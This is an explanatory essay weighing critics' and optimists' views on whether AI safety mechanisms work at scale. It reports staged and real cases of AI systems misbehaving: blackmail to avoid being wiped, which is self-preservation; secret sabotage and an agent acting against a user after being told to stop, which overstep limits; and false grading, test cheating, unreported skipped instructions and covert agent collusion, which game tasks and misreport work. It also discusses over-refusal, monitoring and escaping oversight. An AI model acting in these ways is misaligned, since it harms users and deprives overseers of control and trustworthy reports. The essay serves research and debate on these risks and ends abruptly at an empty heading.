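# Has AI safety research produced safety mechanisms that work at scale?

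## What the question asks

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers look for failure modes, distinct ways a system goes wrong, such as deceiving its user. Others build safety mechanisms, methods that make a failure less frequent or less harmful. Critics say researchers have published many failures but few mechanisms shown to work in real use. Defenders answer that several mechanisms already run in commercial products and that newer models behave better.

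Two results from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrate the difference. In 2025 its researchers published tests that put models from many developers in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known test, a model handling a company's email read that the company was about to wipe it and that an employee who could stop the wipe was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic then revised its safety training, and it reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test.

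The 2025 tests gave researchers a failure they could reproduce and count. A machine that coerces people so that it can keep running had mostly appeared in arguments and fiction. Now developers had a measured rate of this behavior that they could try to lower. The retraining added a remedy in models that the public uses, with measurements before and after.

Neither result measures how often models behave this way in ordinary work. The 96% rate came from a scene built to tempt the model, and the zero in the same scene does not show what newer models do in situations nobody thought to test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of the retraining, that the zero is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored near zero after training on scenes much like the test but misbehaved far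 more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also designed the test, retrained the models and scored the outcome itself, and Kutasov and colleagues list replication by other companies among the work still to do.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers in a new set of staged scenarios and found other failures. Models, including Claude models, secretly altered code, helped a user hide fraud, graded other models falsely and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one experiment, a model had to grade transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, so the correct grade was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the false grade in 85.6% of 90 trials when the prompt stated that developers would use a "non-compliant" grade to train such refusals away, and in 16.7%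 when the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite grade. Lynch and colleagues stress that none of their cases is a real-world incident and that they searched deliberately for failures. Their findings do not refute the remedy for blackmail, but they suggest that repairing one failure is weak evidence about the next.

### How developers make a language model and put it to use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into an output text. In pretraining, developers run an immense body of text and other data through the model, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months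 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from people's preferences or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Much safety training happens at this stage, with developers rewarding behavior such as honest answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Since the start of 2025, developers have also drawn more and more of their capability gains from post-training, so safety training happens alongside a great deal of training for other purposes. Many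 current models also write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

An AI product contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. A developer can therefore build a safety mechanism into a model's weights through training, or add one to the surrounding software, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

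An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a browser, a memory and a computer, and to software that lets it work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. People have less chance to step in before an agent causes harm than they do with a chatbot, because an agent can take actions such as sending an email itself, while a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person acts on it.

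Researchers treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems. Misuse is harm that a user intends, as when someone asks for help with a weapon. Misalignment is harm from a model pursuing something its developers and users did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing that. Lynch and colleagues describe a case from outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

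One scene staged by Lynch and colleagues shows both misuse and misalignment. A fictional company founder asks an agent to tidy up records that show a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the entry for him, which is misuse. In another, it worked against him from his own laptop, passing facts to a lawyer and then warning the investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues class this as misalignment, even though the motive looks decent, and think the model should have declined to help any further. The distinction also affects what a remedy has to do, because a filter can catch a dangerous request, but a misaligned act may follow from a harmless one.

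Researchers learn about either danger mainly through evaluations, which test what a model can do, or tends to do, under conditions the tester sets. The blackmail scene tests a tendency. When an evaluation involves an agent, testers usually put it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems, so that a destructive command does no real damage. Developers train agents in sandboxes too. These settings are safe because they are artificial, but that also limits what people can infer from them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

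A safety mechanism counts as deployed when it runs on a model that people outside the research team use for real work, whether they are members of the public, business customers or staff at the company that built the model. A filter is deployed when it is switched on and screening traffic, and a training method is deployed when a model trained with it is in service. Deployment doesn't show how well a mechanism works, since a company can ship a filter that stops very little.

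### What "at scale" can mean

The words "at scale" cover three different claims, and people who argue about whether safety mechanisms work can easily have different ones in mind.

The plainest meaning of "at scale" concerns the number of uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. A mechanism that fails once in 100,000 requests will look perfect in a laboratory, but it will fail about a hundred times a day on a service that handles ten million requests a day. Research tests are far too small to reveal such rates. Lynch and colleagues ran their sabotage scene 20 times on each of twelve models, and ten of the models never secretly sabotaged the work. Yet by the 95% interval formula they use, 20 clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%. Large numbers of users also include people who try to get round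 the mechanism, and some of them still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. How low the failure rate has to be depends on the use, and Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques do not bring it low enough for many high-stakes settings.

A mechanism may also have to work on larger and more capable models than the one on which researchers developed it. For example, until Claude 4, Anthropic taught its models good conduct almost entirely through conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues report that this was enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but stopped being enough when models began to act as agents, in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic has applied newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvement each time. But most of the controlled experiments used its small and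 mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

The hardest claim is that a mechanism will keep working once people can no longer check what the model does. Post-training depends on scoring the model's work correctly. If a model writes a proof or a security system that no reviewer can follow, the reviewer may reward work that only looks right, and training will then teach the model to produce more of it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to supervise such work, often by having other AI systems help the human judge. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks oversight methods have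 so far done better than he expected, but he expects that with models far beyond human ability "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

Success on one of these counts does not imply success on the others. A filter can screen millions of requests a day for years without helping anyone supervise a model whose work nobody understands. A supervision method might work well on very capable models in experiments but be too slow or expensive for ordinary traffic.

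### How the field got here

AI safety research is older than the systems it now studies. For most of the 2010s its central arguments were about hypothetical machines, and many who made them thought that people might have to get alignment right on the first attempt or face extinction. The leading systems of the time were not reassuring. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see how anyone could teach human values to a program like that. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned some of these worries into a list of open problems in machine learning that researchers could study by experiment, and others drew up their own lists. As late as 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in AI, were debating whether machines would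 ever grasp human values.

Language models changed that debate, since pretraining on human writing gave them a working familiarity with what people value. They also moved much of the research into the companies that sell them. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years by first building an AI that could do alignment research, as Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike has since moved to Anthropic, which assessed a model family's alignment during training for the first time with Claude 4. Researchers in such teams can find a fault in one model and try a remedy in the next, which has persuaded some of them that nobody needs to succeed at the first attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that he had left his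 safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Because so much of the research happens inside companies, outsiders depend on them for much of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that the public knows least about the models companies use internally.

Critics answer that the field has learned to find failures but not to prevent them dependably, while companies are building towards AI far smarter than people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said of building such AI that "we don't know how to do that safely" (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Optimists answer that working methods exist, that companies improve them with each generation of models, and that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", as Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who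 leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under his forum name, evhub, he wrote that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones.

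## The case that the field has mainly produced lists of failures

Critics give four reasons to think that safety research has produced many findings but little protection. Researchers may be choosing problems because those problems are easy. Fixes for today's models may not work on far more capable ones. Developers may have shown far less safety than people should demand. And harm may depend so much on how people use a model that changes to the model cannot prevent it. A reader can accept one of these arguments without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

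### Why researchers might choose the wrong problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth says he thinks most safety researchers work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the ones that will decide whether humanity survives AI. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

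Wentworth uses two invented newcomers to explain how this could happen. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, but easy to see that he has produced something. If this happens across a field, most of the people who stay will be like Bob.

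Wentworth says company leaders choose among experts in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first will prefer the adviser whose theory seems to permit it. Wentworth also thinks that individuals avoid hard problems before funders have any say. A third invented researcher, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. The failure would then go undetected, so training could not correct it. She cannot see where to begin, so she returns to something easier and justifies this afterwards, for example by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problem.

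Wentworth's account would help explain why there are so many lists of failures, though he does not discuss them. A researcher can show within months that a model lies or cheats in a test, and that demonstration is a finished result. Showing that a fix will work in systems nobody has built yet takes much longer, and may not be possible.

Wentworth's explanation from incentives assumes that the field is making a mistake, as he openly says. He concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A critical reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues, thought that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer also cited a comment by Leo Gao that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth praises ILIAD, a theory conference where he found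 many people making progress on the core problems, so the selection he describes has exceptions. The clearest evidence against him would be a method that came from work on an easy problem and later worked on AI systems whose output people cannot check.

### Whether repairs survive a large gain in capability

Wentworth refers readers partly to *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for the claim that most research misses the important problems. Soares goes through about a dozen plans and asks whether each deals with what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, while its alignment does not.

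Soares mainly compares AI development to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Soares expects AI systems to pick up many abilities in a similar way, outside the training that developers use to correct them. A system would then have options and ideas that its safety training did not cover. Tools for reading its internal workings could fail at the same time. Soares imagines someone who scans animal brains throughout evolution and has largely decoded the visual system by the time primates appear, but then cannot follow a human thinking about topology.

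Liron Shapira (2026), in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, makes a similar argument about the newest research. He calls it "safety through psychoanalysis", because companies invent scenes for a model and draw conclusions about its personality. The blackmail test is one example. Shapira thinks the quirks these tests find belong to an immature technology. Early computer engineers had to think about the electrical behavior of their components, but nobody now predicts what a computer will do by studying its transistors. He similarly expects AI models' personalities to disappear once the models become much better than people at bringing about outcomes, and he thinks knowing the old quirks won't help then.

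That comparison is incomplete, because people can often predict a computer's behavior from its software even though they cannot predict it from its transistors, and training may do for an AI system what software does for a computer. A reader of Shapira's post also found that it relied too heavily on the analogy and offered a version without it, in which a sufficiently capable system is a general engine that someone could direct toward any goal. Safety then depends on controlling the goal, and the model's character matters little. Whether goals and abilities are separable in this way is disputed. In a dialogue that Soares imagined after talking to Evan Hubinger, Hubinger's side replies that a modern model's values are hard to separate from its capabilities and its training. Soares accepts that values and capabilities are fairly closely linked today but doubts that they will stay linked.

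Some of the people Soares criticised replied to him. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were training image classifiers to detect ambiguity. In their labelled pictures, a face's expression always matched the word written on it, so a classifier could learn to rely on either. They wanted a classifier given a smiling face with "SAD" written on it to detect the conflict and request help from a person. Gorman argued that if alignment has to be ready before very powerful AI arrives, researchers must scale the problem down to something they can study now. Soares thought the technique was worth having but could not see how it would help anyone direct a system whose abilities extended beyond its training.

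Soares and Shapira can accept that safety training works on current models, so Anthropic's success in its own blackmail test is not evidence against their view, and it is harder to say what would be. When people propose waiting for signs of trouble, Soares replies that he does not expect "all that much more advance evidence than we've got already". For now his view rests mostly on argument and analogy, and if he is right, researchers may have no safe way to test it.

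Results from weaker systems could still make it more or less plausible that alignment lags behind capability. It would seem less plausible if models gained a great deal of ability from memory, tools or working together and kept their trained conduct throughout. Anthropic's experience with agents gives some support to both sides, since its older safety training fell short but newer methods then helped. Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes in Transformer that he expects people to get more than one attempt, because new models need too much capital and improve too slowly during training for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

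### How safe AI would have to be

Even a lasting repair might fall short of what people demand from other dangerous technologies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his standard on nuclear power in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, he argues, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Heads of AI companies have put the chance of a catastrophe far higher: Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%.

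Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives a ten-million-fold shortfall. Russell's own figures vary. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A few months later he spoke of "a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

These factors are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. The reactor limit applies to a single year, while the executives' percentages come with no time limit, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction. A 25% risk spread over 25 years is about 1% a year, which reduces the shortfall from 25 million to about one million. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". But more hopeful guesses still leave a wide gap. David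 Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reports. The low end of his new range is still five million times the looser of Russell's two limits.

Russell's main concern is who has to prove that AI is safe, so his argument does not depend on an exact factor. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026), he compares slowing AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants developers to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before they can proceed, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. A list of repaired failures would not be enough, since it covers only the failures somebody looked for. Russell also doubts that developers can add safety at the end. According to Mint,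 he told the New Delhi audience that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that no amount of papering over will fix it.

A developer could meet Russell's demand with a demonstration that independent experts accept, although ordinary tests cannot directly measure a failure rate as low as his limits. It could also reply that his standard, which sets out what a developer should prove before releasing a system that might escape human control, is too strict for judging a single mechanism. A filter that stops half of all attempts to get help with a weapon prevents harm, even though it comes nowhere near reducing the risk of extinction to one in a billion.

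### Harm that depends on how people use a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think that companies often look for safety in the model itself, which is the wrong place. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline looks like any other office email. The danger is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model would have to refuse to write any emails at all to guarantee that it never writes a phishing email.

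Similarly, someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask biology questions that honest scientists also ask. A propagandist could request an accurate news summary and add misleading context later. None of these people needs a jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into giving help its developers trained it to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that a model trained to refuse will help some attackers and turn away some honest users.

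They would put most defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company can also review an account after it has made hundreds of requests, which give far more evidence of a user's intentions than one request does. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers already think about other machines this way. Engineers assess a self-driving car against the road layouts and speed limits it will meet, whereas research on the most advanced AI models typically considers dangers without reference to any particular use.

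Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title. They write mainly about misuse and say their reasoning applies less strongly to many other failures, including accidents. They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they do not call alignment work useless. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where it is used.

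The blackmail test supports his point. The model had information about whom it was threatening, so it did not lack context, and retraining it was a reasonable remedy. Agents generally have more information about their surroundings than chatbots do, although a careful attacker can still hide the purpose of a request. Stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be a model that reliably refused attackers who disguised or divided their requests but still helped honest people who asked nearly the same questions.

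### Where the critics disagree

These critics make different arguments. Soares and Shapira expect repairs to work for now and break when systems become far more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model to refuse requests solves the problem of misuse even today. If a new model refused every question about weapons in a test, Soares could accept that as a real success and still expect it not to last. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether an attacker could get the same help through ordinary questions.

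They also disagree about the value of finding failures. Shapira calls the study of current models' behavior a distraction. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to keep attacking models, so that others can learn what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for abuses it cannot prevent. Soares supports research into models' internal workings, but he expects it mainly to help some other plan that does not exist yet.

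Russell told Whitworth that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky see no way to make superintelligent AI safe. Russell said he thinks it is possible, by a long and difficult path that companies are not following. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does predict an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. But in his earlier essay, Soares called the problem "normally hard" and attributed his pessimism to how few people were working on it.

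The critics also propose different remedies. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and keep them largely apart from the existing field. Russell puts his hope in regulation. Soares would welcome strong international coordination, but he doubts that officials can tell real solutions from bad ones, and Russell's barrier would work only if they could.

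## The case that working methods exist and are improving

Soares fears that an AI system's abilities will outpace its alignment. AI companies ran something like a small trial of that idea in 2025, when they trained their models with far more reinforcement learning than before. Researchers had reason to expect that a model rewarded for reaching goals might adopt aims its developers never intended, and then deceive anyone who could get in the way. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the models of early 2025 made him "pretty nervous". Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. He wrote a memo about it for his colleagues.

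By January 2026 Leike thought the memo had aged badly. Reinforcement learning was still growing, yet Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, had shown large improvements within six months, including in OpenAI's and Google's models. Leike was most struck by how simple the remedies were. To reduce the kind of misconduct seen in the blackmail test, Anthropic used some worked examples, extra prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the model that assigns the rewards. He reports that the misconduct fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

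Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, so its score of zero is weak evidence for Leike's view. Claude Opus 4.5's better behavior in unfamiliar situations is stronger evidence, because it suggests that developers can do more than train away the one failure they have just measured.

### Why the next repair might work too

Past repairs are a poor guide to future models unless there is some reason to expect the next repair to succeed. The optimists' main reason is that models are pretrained on human writing and inherit from it what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "a vast range of humanlike motivations", according to Transformer. Safety training then has to select and strengthen motivations the model already has, which should be easier than creating them from nothing.

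Fourteen years ago David Dalrymple was not worried about AI. Then AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he realised that a machine could acquire dangerous strategic skill without any wisdom. He has since become more optimistic. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue between Vals and Dalrymple, who uses the nickname davidad, he says that today's language models are probably "in the right basin". He compares a model to a ball that rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. Human literature places the model in a good valley, and further training and reflection should carry it down. He doesn't think that present models are anywhere near the bottom, and he says that a system trained from scratch on rewards alone could still turn out as cold as AlphaZero, a later game-playing program. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he concedes that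 a system can be skilled without being moral. But the most efficient way to build a capable strategist turned out to involve learning nearly every human concept, and he thinks this makes alignment "much much easier" than he once believed.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso relies more on experiments. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025), he argues that models mostly try to do what their developers want, and that many demonstrations of bad behavior are misunderstandings. One of his examples is an Apollo Research test in which a model worked as a share trader. Colleagues told it about a coming merger, reminded it that trading on the news might be illegal, and said that everyone was counting on it. The model bought the shares and then covered this up. Garriga-Alonso compares it to an employee who guesses what the boss wants but will not say aloud. The misconduct almost disappeared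 when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, and occurred nearly every time when they encouraged them.

That fits his reading, but it also means that good conduct depended on someone foreseeing the temptation and writing an instruction about it. A second experiment he cites avoids this weakness. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used it to set the rewards in training. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The danger was that the model would learn to fool the detector, but Garriga-Alonso says the detector kept working throughout, even though nobody updated it.

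The optimists also expect progress to stay gradual, which is why Garriga-Alonso thinks people will get more than one attempt. He argues that if each model is only slightly better than the last, the older model can help supervise the newer one. Leike likewise expects safeguards to develop step by step along with the models.

However, a failure might be hard to undo even if no model ever seized power. If developers use a flawed model to help train its successor, the successor may inherit the flaw, and people would have to notice it before they could correct it. Progress may also stop being gradual. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects AI systems to take over AI research entirely around 2030 or 2031. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), his middle estimate is that four or five years' worth of progress would then happen in a single year. Developers now have months to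 study each model's faults, but at that pace they would have weeks.

Garriga-Alonso admits that he is "not fully convinced" of his own thesis, and he wants developers to keep doing the obvious safety work and watching for signs of trouble. He had expected jailbreaks to become rarer as models grew more capable, but he reports that the research group FAR.AI found that larger models without specific safety training were not consistently better at resisting them.

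### Handing the problem to an automated researcher

Leike's largest concession, about "easy mode", is that many of Anthropic's remedies depend on people being able to read what models write and judge its quality. Once models do work that nobody understands, he says, developers would be trying to raise their score on a test whose contents they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

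His answer is still the plan of his old Superalignment team at OpenAI, which is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and that they can trust to do it. Checking such a model should be feasible, because alignment research is the subject its supervisors know best. If human researchers could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with the same ability could too.

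Leike thinks this researcher is close. Over 2025 Claude took over almost all of his team's research coding and most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Several branches of the research also now produce a number that a model can try to improve. Judging which questions are worth asking is harder to automate, and Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising such tasks. As a workaround, he suggests letting models try a great many ideas, keeping the interesting results and having the models repeat those experiments several times.

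A reader who commented on the essay found a weakness in this plan. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because they make different mistakes, while copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same ones. Repeating an experiment catches chance errors but not a bad assumption that every copy shares. The reader added that every stage of research requires judgement, even choosing which results to plot, so nobody can separate out the doubtful parts for people to check.

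Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that a model's behavior as a chatbot or limited assistant is "very little evidence" of how it will act when it is far more capable and works more independently.

Greenblatt has used some of the models that Leike's case rests on. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which he wrote in April 2026, describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and then extend it, the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, caught some of these problems, but a misleading write-up could lead it to judge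 the work sound. Greenblatt says he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest".

He thinks the models behave this way because training rewarded them for looking successful on tasks that were hard to grade, not because they are sabotaging anything on purpose. He also warns that he pushes models to their limits, so most users will see less of this. He gives about a 70% chance that these particular faults will be greatly reduced within a year, but he expects them to last on work where even experts disagree and a quick check is not enough, which unfortunately includes much alignment research.

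Leike could reply that he never claimed today's Claude is ready for the job. But Greenblatt's experience weakens one part of the plan, because even supervisors who know the subject better than anyone can be misled if they rely on the model's own account of what it did.

### Better models, higher stakes

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accepts much of the optimists' evidence but still thinks the field is falling behind. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) plots his intuitions rather than data. In his judgement, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the damage they could now do. If a new model makes half as many serious mistakes but people trust it with ten times as much, they may well be worse off.

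Barak says nobody has fully solved dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attack, or reward hacking, in which a model games the measure it is scored by. He adds that researchers have mostly studied how one model behaves in one conversation, while companies are starting to run huge numbers of agents together. He also argues that current models are not aligned well enough to take over safety research. He says AI can help, but the work will take many rounds of experiments, while companies keep giving models more responsibility.

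His best news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point at which people can reliably supervise them at scale. He connects this with researchers not having seen much scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He warns that if scheming or collusion became more common, developers would struggle even to measure how aligned a model is, because models already know a good deal about their own situation.

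Greenblatt told Patel how the present methods might stop working. Developers test a model, notice something bad, trace it to part of the training and change that part. He said this loop works for current systems but breaks down once a model is extremely capable, has learned a great deal about how it is tested and does things people cannot follow. Developers would then catch some of its cheating late and penalise it, which could teach the model either to stop cheating or to hide the evidence for longer.

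Patel asked why anyone should expect the second outcome, since parents punish children for lying and most children grow up reasonably honest instead of waiting decades to rob their parents. Greenblatt replied that children are born with social instincts, and that models go through vastly more training, so they have many more chances to learn exactly which kinds of cheating get rewarded. Patel also objected that on this view the danger grows as test results improve, so no result could count against it. Greenblatt disagreed, saying that better scores are evidence of better models and that he would worry more if scores were getting worse. But he suspects that models recognise most of these tests, so he gives good scores less weight than Leike does.

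Transformer reports that he estimates the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and the world invested heavily in safety. He and Leike disagree partly about how much of that effort remains to be made.

### Changes of mind in 2026

Dalrymple has become more optimistic. In January 2026 he put the chance of human extinction at 5–8%, assuming no further progress in alignment research, and called a risk of that size unacceptable. By July he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with a written introduction by the AI model Claude Fable 5. He had left Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency by then. He called Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "steps in the wrong direction" and Fable 5 a return to the right track.

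There are reasons not to rely heavily on his estimate. It comes largely from his own long conversations with models, and he warns listeners not to change their views because of his conviction. He also believes that moral truths exist and that capable minds will tend to find them, which he regards as his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He considers it inevitable, and not necessarily bad, that humans will gradually lose power to AI, so readers who consider that loss a catastrophe should not treat his estimate as the chance of avoiding one.

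The podcast appeared shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a test, and the essays by Leike, Garriga-Alonso and Barak are older. The incidents of that summer are most relevant to Barak's good news about collusion. As Patel recounts, OpenAI revealed in August that its agents had secretly left notes for one another for about a month to do better in evaluations. This makes the absence of collusion a less secure basis for monitoring than it seemed in March, though it does not show that a model assigned to monitor another would protect it.

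Greenblatt, speaking soon after these disclosures, thought it plausible that finding and fixing faults would soon start to fail, though he was not sure. He had also noticed that while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated by repeating a narrow trick that had worked in training, newer models seemed to pursue high scores more generally and found new ways to cheat.

Pachocki, the chief scientist at Barak's company, sounded more worried than Barak had. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Pachocki warns that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities and that people are quickly losing the ability to monitor what models do. Barak wrote something close to the first point in March, but the loss of monitoring threatens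 the method he was most hopeful about.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the pace of AI development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Amodei still expects AI to benefit humanity if developers use the extra time well. Leike had warned in January that automated research might leave people little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

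## What would show that a technique works at scale

Leike and Greenblatt have seen much the same test results but disagree about how far to trust them. Part of their disagreement concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so no data can settle it. The rest is about how well good test results predict what will happen in use, a question that engineers and medical researchers faced long ago.

If a company reports that a new safety mechanism has almost eliminated some failure, seven tests would help show whether to believe the report.

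1. Failures fell against a baseline. Without a figure for the same model with the mechanism switched off, nobody can tell whether the mechanism did anything.
2. The cost in usefulness and computing is acceptable. A chatbot that refuses every request never helps a criminal, but nobody would use it.
3. The mechanism survives adaptive attack, meaning attack by people who know how the defence works. Criminals change their methods when something stops them.
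4. It works on failures that its builders did not use to develop it. Training against one failure can leave others in place, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
5. It works on larger and more capable models than the one its builders started with, because companies soon replace their models.
6. Somebody has measured its effect in deployment. Real users do things that testers never thought of, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
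7. Outsiders have checked the result. A company that designs the mechanism, the test and the scoring can make the same mistake in all three, and it has an interest in good news.

A mechanism can be worth having without passing all seven tests. The tests for baseline, cost, adaptive attack and deployment matter most for a filter that screens today's traffic. Those for larger models and unfamiliar failures matter more for a training method meant to last. When people cannot check a model's work, researchers need another source of right answers before they can count failures. They often report "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's best performance that a method closes.

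### Comparing like with like

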